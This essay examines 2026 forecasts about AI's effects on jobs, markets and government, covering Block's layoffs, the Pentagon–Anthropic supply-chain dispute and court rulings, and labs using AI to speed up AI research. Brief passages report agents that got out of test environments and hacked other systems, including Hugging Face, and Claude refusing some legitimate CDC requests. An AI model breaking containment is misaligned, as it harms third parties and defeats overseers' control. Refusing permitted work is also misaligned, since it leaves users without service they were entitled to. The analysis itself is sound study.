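There are good reasons to think Block did. It had grown from under 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 to nearly 13,000 four years later, so even after the cuts it was much larger than before the pandemic. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports that the company had been restructuring and repeatedly cutting jobs since 2024 because its share price lagged. On 7 February, less than three weeks before the announcement, *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas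 and Mason, 2026) reported that hundreds of employees had been warned that their jobs were at risk.

Dorsey also had an incentive to emphasise AI, because crediting it for layoffs makes a company sound ahead of its time, while blaming overhiring means admitting a mistake. Block's shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the next morning. Investors may have been rewarding the lower wage bill rather than the explanation, but other chief executives could see that Block's shares had risen after it announced job cuts and credited AI.

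Mollick writes that AI's role in the layoffs was probably "greatly exaggerated", then in the next paragraph that they "were not about AI". The evidence supports the first, weaker claim. The efficiency drive already under way would have cut up to 10% of jobs, or about 1,000, which is at most a quarter of the total, so something else persuaded Dorsey to go much further. Bloomberg notes that Block had invested heavily in AI and built its own agent, Goose, so its managers had some experience of what the tools could do.

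Managers may also lay people off because they expect AI to take over their work soon, even if it hasn't yet. Bloomberg writes that Block described its decision as a bet on how AI would change productivity, which fits this reading. To show that AI had already replaced the workers, Block would have to show which of their former tasks agents now do and whether the results are as good, which Dorsey's public explanation didn't do.

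Both February events therefore show people acting on beliefs about AI. The consequences were still real, since 4,000 people lost their jobs whether or not an agent could do their work. But these beliefs can spread or reverse even if AI's abilities stay the same.

### Jobs for young people

A single company can't show whether AI is reducing employment generally. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a count of more than 100,000 technology workers laid off in 2025, with AI given as a primary reason in over half the cases. But that count relies on employers' own explanations, which Block's case shows can be weak evidence.

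Researchers learn more by comparing occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks with those in which it can do few. In an August 2026 Stanford paper whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. This is a relative gap, not the share of these young workers who lost their jobs. If employment in the exposed jobs fell from 100 to 89 while employment in the comparison group rose from 100 to 110, the gap would be 19%, even though employment in the exposed jobs had fallen by only 11%.

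In October, the Banque de France reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. It found no discernible fall in total employment. Both can be true because hiring can fall sharply while headcount barely changes. If a company with 100 employees normally replaces the ten who leave each year but one year replaces only eight, its hiring falls by 20% and its headcount by 2%.

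Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. According to Head Topics' November account, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests a wider cause, such as a weak economy, that would have hurt young applicants anyway. The French comparison is designed to allow for a general decline by measuring whether hiring fell further in exposed jobs, but it can't exclude other causes that affect those jobs specifically. For example, technology companies that hired too many people during the pandemic, as Block seems to have done, would later have recruited fewer programmers with or without AI.

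The decline began in late 2022, three years before the shift to agents that Mollick describes, so agents can't have caused its first years. Chatbots could have, but ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, and few companies would have cut hiring because of it within weeks. Higher interest rates are a likelier cause of the earliest part of the decline.

Together, the studies make it fairly likely that AI has begun to reduce openings for young people in some occupations, and unlikely that it has caused large job losses overall. Dramatic layoffs also seem to be the wrong place to look for its effects. In the version of Fofanah's simulation with the highest unemployment, companies dismissed nobody, but people lost out because AI systems filled vacancies they would otherwise have filled. Such damage would be much less visible than anything that happened in Mollick's week, because there would be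 no announcement and no jump in a share price.

### Why slow institutions would lurch

In June Mollick offered an explanation for sudden shocks that doesn't depend on the February examples. He thinks slow institutions catch up with AI in sudden jumps. AI can't really threaten a business model, he writes, "until suddenly it can," and then share prices swing. Governments likewise improvise policy once AI becomes a danger to cybersecurity.

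The size of the jerks depends on how often an institution checks what AI can do. At METR's rate for the period since 2023, the length of task that AI can do grows about sevenfold in a year. A company that reconsiders its plans once a year meets all of that growth at once, while a person who tries the latest tools every month sees the same smooth growth in steps of less than a fifth. Citrini uses the same idea in its memo, where companies set their 2026 software budgets in late 2025, before they understand what agents can do, and get a shock at the mid-year review.

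Mollick's claim that the gap "only widens" is true even of an institution whose plans are always one year out of date. When the best AI can do 12-hour tasks, its plans are based on AI that can do tasks of about 1.7 hours. A year later, if progress continues at the same pace, AI can do 83-hour tasks and the plans are based on 12-hour ones. The ratio is still about seven to one, but the difference has grown from about 10 hours to 71. Whether the shocks get worse depends on whether the ratio or the difference matters more, and for many decisions it is probably the ratio.

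This explanation fits budgets and laws better than it fits the stock market. Traders don't wait for an annual review, and they try to anticipate a threshold long before AI reaches it, so slowness is unlikely to be the whole reason when markets swing suddenly. Krugman has a simpler explanation for the February falls. He compares the memo to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened Americans who were already worried about depression and war. Investors in February 2026 were worried about tariffs and a possible attack on Iran, and were ready to believe an alarming story.

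If shocks come from AI crossing thresholds, as Mollick argues, they should follow new abilities, and the losses should last when the ability actually threatens a business. If they come from anxious investors, as Krugman suggests, an essay can set them off as easily as a product, and prices should recover when the mood improves. The recovery in software shares looks more like Krugman's account. IBM's fall is a better example for Mollick's account than the Citrini episode he chose, because it followed an announcement about something Claude could do. Smith also distinguishes real announcements from Citrini's scenario.

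Even the 13% fall in IBM's shares reflected a forecast of lost business, not a measured loss. A fair test would compare share prices in the months after many such product announcements with those after alarming essays that contained nothing new. Mollick's explanation would gain support if the falls after announcements usually lasted and were followed by lower revenue, while the falls after essays usually faded.

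## The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

On 27 February, the day after Block announced its layoffs, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The order followed months of argument over two uses of Claude that Anthropic refused to allow: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human. In his essay two weeks later, Mollick described the dispute as a conflict over who should control the rules for the government's use of Claude, and wrote that the issues were "still not completely clear". Court filings have since clarified many of them.

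### What the contract allowed

The most detailed account is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other contractors' platforms. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

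Anthropic gave military users more freedom than its ordinary customers, letting them use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But the military's terms always ruled out the two disputed uses. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those terms, because it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts and couldn't alter or switch off a model that the Pentagon was already running.

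In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into all of the department's AI contracts, so the demand applied to Anthropic's rivals as well.

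Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He thought AI was "simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence and offered to work with the Pentagon on their reliability. On surveillance, he worried that AI was already too capable. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anybody's life. Better models would therefore strengthen this objection while weakening the one to autonomous weapons.

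### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that might let someone sabotage or tamper with government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions.

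Amodei refused on 26 February. He pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential. Forcing Anthropic to keep supplying Claude would have been an odd response to a fear that Anthropic might sabotage it, although a government can depend on a supplier it distrusts.

Trump announced his order on social media the next afternoon, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase Claude out. About an hour later Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, that would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as answering email.

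The formal letter that reached Anthropic on 4 March was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. More than a hundred business customers still contacted Anthropic with concerns about the measures, and the company told the court that the full restrictions could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

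Negotiations continued throughout. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo justifying the label, dated it 2 March. Two days later he wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract.

### What rival companies did

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater" in a message to staff that later leaked. On 5 March he apologised for the message's tone, but added that OpenAI itself had described its announcement of the deal as confusing. Hegseth had already told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers that had never raised the same concerns.

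Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's rivals, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Four technology trade associations filed another.

Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that Pentagon officials were fast-tracking the move and had begun to introduce advanced replacement models adapted for the military. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, used records obtained through a lawsuit to describe close relationships between the military and four companies: OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. The dispute therefore does not mean that Anthropic opposes military work.

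### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The Pentagon's best argument rests on democracy, since voters choose the president who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts set the limits. Amodei acknowledged that some of the surveillance he wanted to prevent might be legal, so Anthropic was asking the Pentagon to accept a rule that Congress had not passed. If other suppliers added their own rules, commanders would have to know which lawful actions each piece of software permitted. MeriTalk reports that acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

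Michael gave two examples of what he feared. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to its restrictions. He also cited an Anthropic executive who questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identify this as the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. The phone call is the better example because nobody could run an urgent operation that way.

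Anthropic's best argument is that a company may decide what it sells and on what terms. The Pentagon had accepted these terms for two years without calling them a security risk. A supplier also knows its product's weaknesses better than most buyers, and it has good reason to refuse uses where an error could kill people. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another company if it found the terms unacceptable.

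These arguments are largely compatible. The Pentagon can insist on its terms and Anthropic can refuse them, in which case they stop doing business. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, agrees that a company may decline the government's business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to the uncertainty that arises when a company the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses".

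That dependence is a good reason for the Pentagon to want a quick and orderly replacement, which took more than six months to arrange, but it doesn't justify keeping Anthropic out of unrelated business. The Pentagon therefore has the stronger case on who decides about lawful military action, and Anthropic on what the government may do to a supplier that refuses.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two different laws to label Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. Lin, in California, blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the label under the second law. Its judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. Anthropic could not then get Pentagon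 contracts but could work with other agencies. Defence contractors could use Claude, but not for Pentagon work.

The courts' later rulings also went in opposite directions.

| | District court, California | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, from a 2010 concern about attacks on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
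| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | 27 August: the label was unlawful | 25 September: the label stands, by two votes to one |
| Reason for the label | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's rights | Harmless, since Anthropic could respond later |

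The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. The older law refers to an "adversary", and an honest supplier that openly refuses certain uses is hard to describe that way. The 2018 law refers to a "person", which includes such a supplier. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority said it did not dispute Lin's reading of the older law.

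The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in her dissent that "manipulate" should therefore cover only similarly deceptive acts. Otherwise, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat. Henderson's reading seems better, because every AI company trains its models to refuse some requests and the majority's definition could cover almost any of them.

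The courts also disagreed about what Anthropic could do to the Pentagon. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Lin found that it couldn't, because a model doesn't change once the Pentagon has installed it. Anthropic can only offer a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before approving. The majority in Washington was more concerned about those new versions, because Anthropic shapes each one through training and the Pentagon can't keep using old models that are "trapped in amber".

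This is a problem for Anthropic because tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic fixed the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice. But a similar refusal during a military operation could be dangerous.

But the same worry applies to every supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. In California, the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other black-box models. The government distrusted Anthropic in particular, but Anthropic had openly said which uses it opposed, and a company planning sabotage would have done better to sign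 the contract and keep quiet.

The rulings are hardest to reconcile on free speech. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them. Michael had written that the risk increased as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The majority in Washington found that the refusal, not Anthropic's support for regulating AI, caused the designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) shows that in April the judges had already called the refusal the "impetus".

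The timing doesn't show whether the government was reacting to Amodei's refusal of the terms or to his criticism of them, because he expressed both in the same public statement. Scientific American quotes a senior official who said before the ban that Anthropic would "pay a price for forcing our hand", which could refer to the negotiations or to the publicity. Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity is stronger evidence, because a failed negotiation explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude but not why the boot supplier should stop too. Lin's conclusion is therefore convincing for the bans announced on social media, while the majority's is at least plausible for the narrower label it reviewed.

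### Where the case stood in December

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that the former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians were among those who supported the request.

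The petition was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but Henderson's dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling also give the judges reasons to rehear it.

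For now, the label under the 2018 law remains in force. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Lin's ruling prevents the government from enforcing the wider bans, so Anthropic has lost the Pentagon as a customer but kept its access to the rest of the government.

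### Whether greater ability causes the conflicts

Mollick predicted that as AI improved, more policymakers would take an interest in governing it, "creating conflicts with AI companies". The Pentagon dispute fits that prediction only loosely. Claude's ability did matter, because Hegseth would probably not have cared about its terms if it weren't useful. But the dispute followed a change in the Pentagon's contract policy. Claude didn't cross any threshold of ability that week, and Anthropic had imposed the same two restrictions since 2024.

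Governments and AI companies have since come into contact, and sometimes conflict, in several other ways:

- Mid-2026: The US government temporarily stopped access to two of the most powerful models, Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.
- Early December 2026: The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the methods that keep data secret.
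- 4 December 2026: Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.
- 1 January 2027: New York's RAISE Act takes effect, and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at about the same time.

The cryptography request is the clearest result of greater ability. The companies had found weaknesses in cryptography and told the government about them, though they said there was no immediate threat to the public. They announced no pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The parties were already sharing information but disagreed about how far to go.

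The stop on Fable and GPT-5.6 probably belongs in the same category. It fits Mollick's later point that governments improvise policy when AI suddenly becomes a cybersecurity threat. Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the administration may have made matters worse for Fable. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) calls the episode the company's "latest spat" with the administration and reports that Anthropic got past it on 30 June. But the quarrel can't explain why the government also stopped a model from OpenAI, which had a Pentagon deal.

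The European investigations would follow from incidents in which agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Both companies disclosed such incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Weaker agents couldn't have done this, but poor containment also played a part. The Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their makers only since 2 August 2026, so a similar incident a year earlier would have been much less likely to lead to a formal case. According to The Next Web, some lawyers think the law doesn't apply to such tests because it exempts research.

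The state laws come from ordinary politics. *New York RAISE Act*, an article by The Paypers (2026), explains that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A company can come under the law because its sales grew, even if its models didn't improve. Illinois goes further on oversight and is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Legislators were responding partly to what they expected AI to become able to do, but companies can prepare for a reporting deadline months in advance, which makes it very different from the sudden shocks in Mollick's forecast.

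A conflict caused by what AI can do should involve every company with comparably capable models, whatever its politics. The access stop and the cryptography request each involved both Anthropic and OpenAI. The Pentagon, however, singled out Anthropic while signing a deal with its closest competitor, which suggests that the contract and the quarrel mattered much more than the technology.

Mollick was therefore right that there would be more conflicts, and greater AI ability very probably caused two of the listed conflicts. This supports his explanation only modestly, because large industries often clash with governments even when their products change slowly. A stronger test would check whether governments usually act within weeks of a new ability appearing, and whether their actions affect all the companies that have it.

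More capable AI can also bring the two sides together. In April, while the Pentagon was still defending its label in court, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity. White House officials met Amodei on 17 April to discuss working together. Lin cites news reports from around that time that the NSA, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos. Mollick also predicts "increasing entanglement between AI companies and policymaking", which describes 2026 better than his forecast of conflict does.

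## The labs' plan to have AI build better AI

Mollick expects more shocks like those of 2026 mainly because of recursive self-improvement (RSI), the AI companies' plan to use AI to build better AI. He relies on three statements from early 2026, made by the head of Anthropic, the head of Google DeepMind, and OpenAI, and concludes that RSI is on the roadmap of "every major AI company". Statements from three companies don't establish that for all of them, though these three have led the field.

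### Amodei and Hassabis at Davos

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke together at Davos on 20 January 2026, in a session summarised in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei describes a loop in which a company makes models that are good at coding and AI research, then uses them to produce the next generation faster. He guessed that models might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. After that, the question would be how fast the loop closed. He could imagine it taking a few years, but found it very hard to see how it could take longer. He also said that AI can't speed up some parts of the process, including chip manufacturing and the time it takes to train a model.

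Mollick writes that engineers at Anthropic "barely write code themselves anymore". Amodei made a narrower claim, that some of his engineers had told him they no longer wrote code, though they still edited what the model produced and did "the things around it".

Hassabis agreed that AI already helped with coding and some research, but he called fully closing the loop "an unknown". He thought coding and mathematics were easier to automate because their results are verifiable. A prediction about a chemical compound may need a laboratory experiment, which takes time however capable the AI is. He also thought models still couldn't come up with a good question or hypothesis. In messier fields, he said, closing the loop may require artificial general intelligence (AGI). That would reverse the usual account, in which self-improvement produces AGI.

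Mollick mentions Hassabis's doubts in only half a sentence, but they are important to his argument. If Hassabis is right, AI could take over most of the programming at an AI company while people still do the work that determines how fast the field advances.

### What GPT-5.3-Codex did

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls it "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself", the line Mollick quotes. Early versions of the model helped OpenAI's staff train, test and release the later ones.

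Researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run. It tracked patterns during training, analysed the quality of the model's interactions and proposed fixes. It also built applications that showed researchers how the new model behaved differently from earlier ones. Engineers used it to adapt the harness and to find out why the system was reusing too little of its earlier computation. During the launch, Codex adjusted the number of chips in use as traffic rose and fell.

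One OpenAI researcher wanted to know how much more work GPT-5.3-Codex did in each turn. The model wrote simple text-matching rules to count clarifying questions, pleased or annoyed replies and signs of progress, then ran them over all the session logs and wrote a report. The work was useful and might have taken a data analyst days. But OpenAI's examples are mostly software engineering and data analysis, and none shows the model choosing a research direction or inventing a new training method.

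The safety documentation for the same model makes a weaker claim. OpenAI defines a "High" level of self-improvement ability as equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer, and its tests ruled that out for GPT-5.3-Codex. In one test, models had to diagnose 20 real problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, and about as well on a test of reproducing real changes to OpenAI's code. OpenAI had not claimed that GPT-5.2-Codex helped create itself, so what was new in February may have been how heavily the team used the model, not how good it was at research.

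The model may have helped a lot even though it didn't reach that level. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's threshold is very high. AI can save researchers a lot of time long before it can replace one.

### How much the remaining work matters

The value of the time saved depends on the work that AI doesn't speed up. Suppose AI does a share f of the work k times as fast. A project that used to take one year now takes (1 − f) years for the part AI doesn't touch and f/k years for the rest. The whole project therefore speeds up by:

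1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 3.6 times as fast. However fast the AI gets, the project can't go more than five times as fast, because the other 20% of the work takes as long as before.

| Share of work AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
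| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Raising AI's share of the work from 80% to 90% helps more than making the AI ten times faster at the original 80%. A lab should therefore care more about the jobs its agents still can't do than about those they already do well. The last few per cent matter most. If AI works 100 times as fast, raising its share from 95% to 100% increases the overall speed-up from about 17 times to 100 times.

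The formula assumes that every part of the work is necessary and that the mix of tasks stays the same. Researchers can sometimes change the mix, for example by running ten small experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run, so the limit is less strict than the table suggests.

### When the loop accelerates by itself

AI can speed up research a lot without starting a runaway loop. If AI makes research 3.6 times as fast and then helps no further, progress continues at a faster but steady pace. Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of the next one.

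Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether progress would accelerate through better software alone, with no additional chips, if AI could do all AI research. The answer depends on r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Once AI does the research, doubling software efficiency also doubles research effort. Progress then speeds up if r is greater than 1 and slows down if r is less than 1.

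In the simplest version of this model, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 192 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.25 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 6.9 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3 months |

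Eth and Davidson reviewed evidence on past software progress and concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. That evidence is hard to interpret, though, because AI companies' research staff and computing power grew at the same time. If much of the progress came from extra computing power, the value of r for research effort alone is lower than it looks.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years of progress compressed into months. Such forecasts generally require AI to do practically all of the research. As long as people have to do a fifth of the work at their old speed, research can become at most five times faster, no matter how large r is.

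### Compute, data and harder problems

The model above already includes one of the possible bottlenecks Mollick lists, the growing difficulty of research, because a low r means each improvement takes much more effort than the last.

Computing power limits both the training of new models and the experiments that come before it. Suppose a new model takes eight months to build, including a three-month training run. AI that did everything else instantly would cut this to three months, which is only 2.7 times as fast. The experiments before that run also need chips. If a thousand agents had promising ideas but only enough chips to test a hundred at a time, they would spend most of their time waiting. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. This limit could ease, because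 researchers can test some ideas on small models, and AI may find ways to train large ones with less computing power.

Lack of data probably limits models less in programming and mathematics than in other fields, because they can practise on new problems whose answers a computer can check. AI research includes some work of this kind, such as making a training program run faster, but also decisions whose results nobody can check for months, such as which line of research to fund. Self-improvement should therefore help first with the parts of AI research that are easiest to score.

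### How much research agents do

AI can help with research without speeding up the whole field, and it can speed up the field while people still direct the work. The evidence that it helps with research is far stronger than the evidence that it speeds up the field or directs the work itself.

Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. In the company's November figures, the median was $2,400 a day, and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reached $23,000.

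Like the token counts for OpenAI's wider staff, those figures measure how much researchers use agents, not what the agents achieve. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 figure doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace.

OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), came out on 18 November and estimates how often the agents succeed. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents in October completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

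Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, one of the jobs GPT-5.3-Codex did in February, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If a project needs both, the serving code will delay it, and even perfect monitoring would save little more time.

These rates are rough. In its September analysis, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The rates also depend on which tasks researchers choose to give agents. If researchers avoid handing over jobs that look hopeless, the rates overstate how much of all research agents could do. If they hand over harder jobs as their trust grows, the rates understate how much agents have improved.

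Some of the best evidence that AI really helps researchers is less technical. OpenAI's researchers used to bring problems with their experiments to other teams during office hours. Attendance fell at several of those teams' sessions in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal technical support channel also declined. An agent that fixes a broken experiment immediately saves a researcher from waiting for a colleague, even if it produces no research ideas.

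Agents can also find new methods when the goal is clear. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work on alignment research, which tries to make AI behave as people intend. The agents reduced ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The failures were "well-characterized" in that each could be measured, so the agents could try a method, see the score and try again. Much of alignment research concerns failures that nobody yet knows how to measure, and this experiment provides little evidence about whether agents can reduce those.

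### From more code to faster progress

Making researchers faster doesn't necessarily make models improve faster by the same amount. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), who also worked on METR's time horizons, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. He gives this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

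His argument uses the same logic as the bottleneck formula. Suppose researchers spend half their time on code and half on other work, and every result needs a fixed amount of each. Even if coding took no time, they could only double their results and the amount of code they write, so an eightfold increase in code would be impossible. Either the researchers found ways to use code in place of other work, or much of the extra code was worth less than the old.

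Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That is doubtful, because when code is easier to produce, people will use it for things that were once not worth the trouble. For example, a reader replied to Kwa's post that his team could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

Asking staff is no more reliable. METR (2026) reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. In its best-known study of this, from 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but that doesn't make people better at judging how much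 time they save.

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research objects to treating staff productivity as a measure of AI progress. It calls the evidence on how much Anthropic's Mythos model sped up research "extremely limited" and says AI companies can and should do much better.

The most thorough attempt to measure progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic, where they interviewed roughly fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

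METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Its main evidence was Anthropic's version of Epoch's AI capabilities index. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

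Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year ago. The report omits that this speedup applies only to well-specified tasks, the kind AI companies have found easiest to train for. Progress on much harder research problems may not be any faster.

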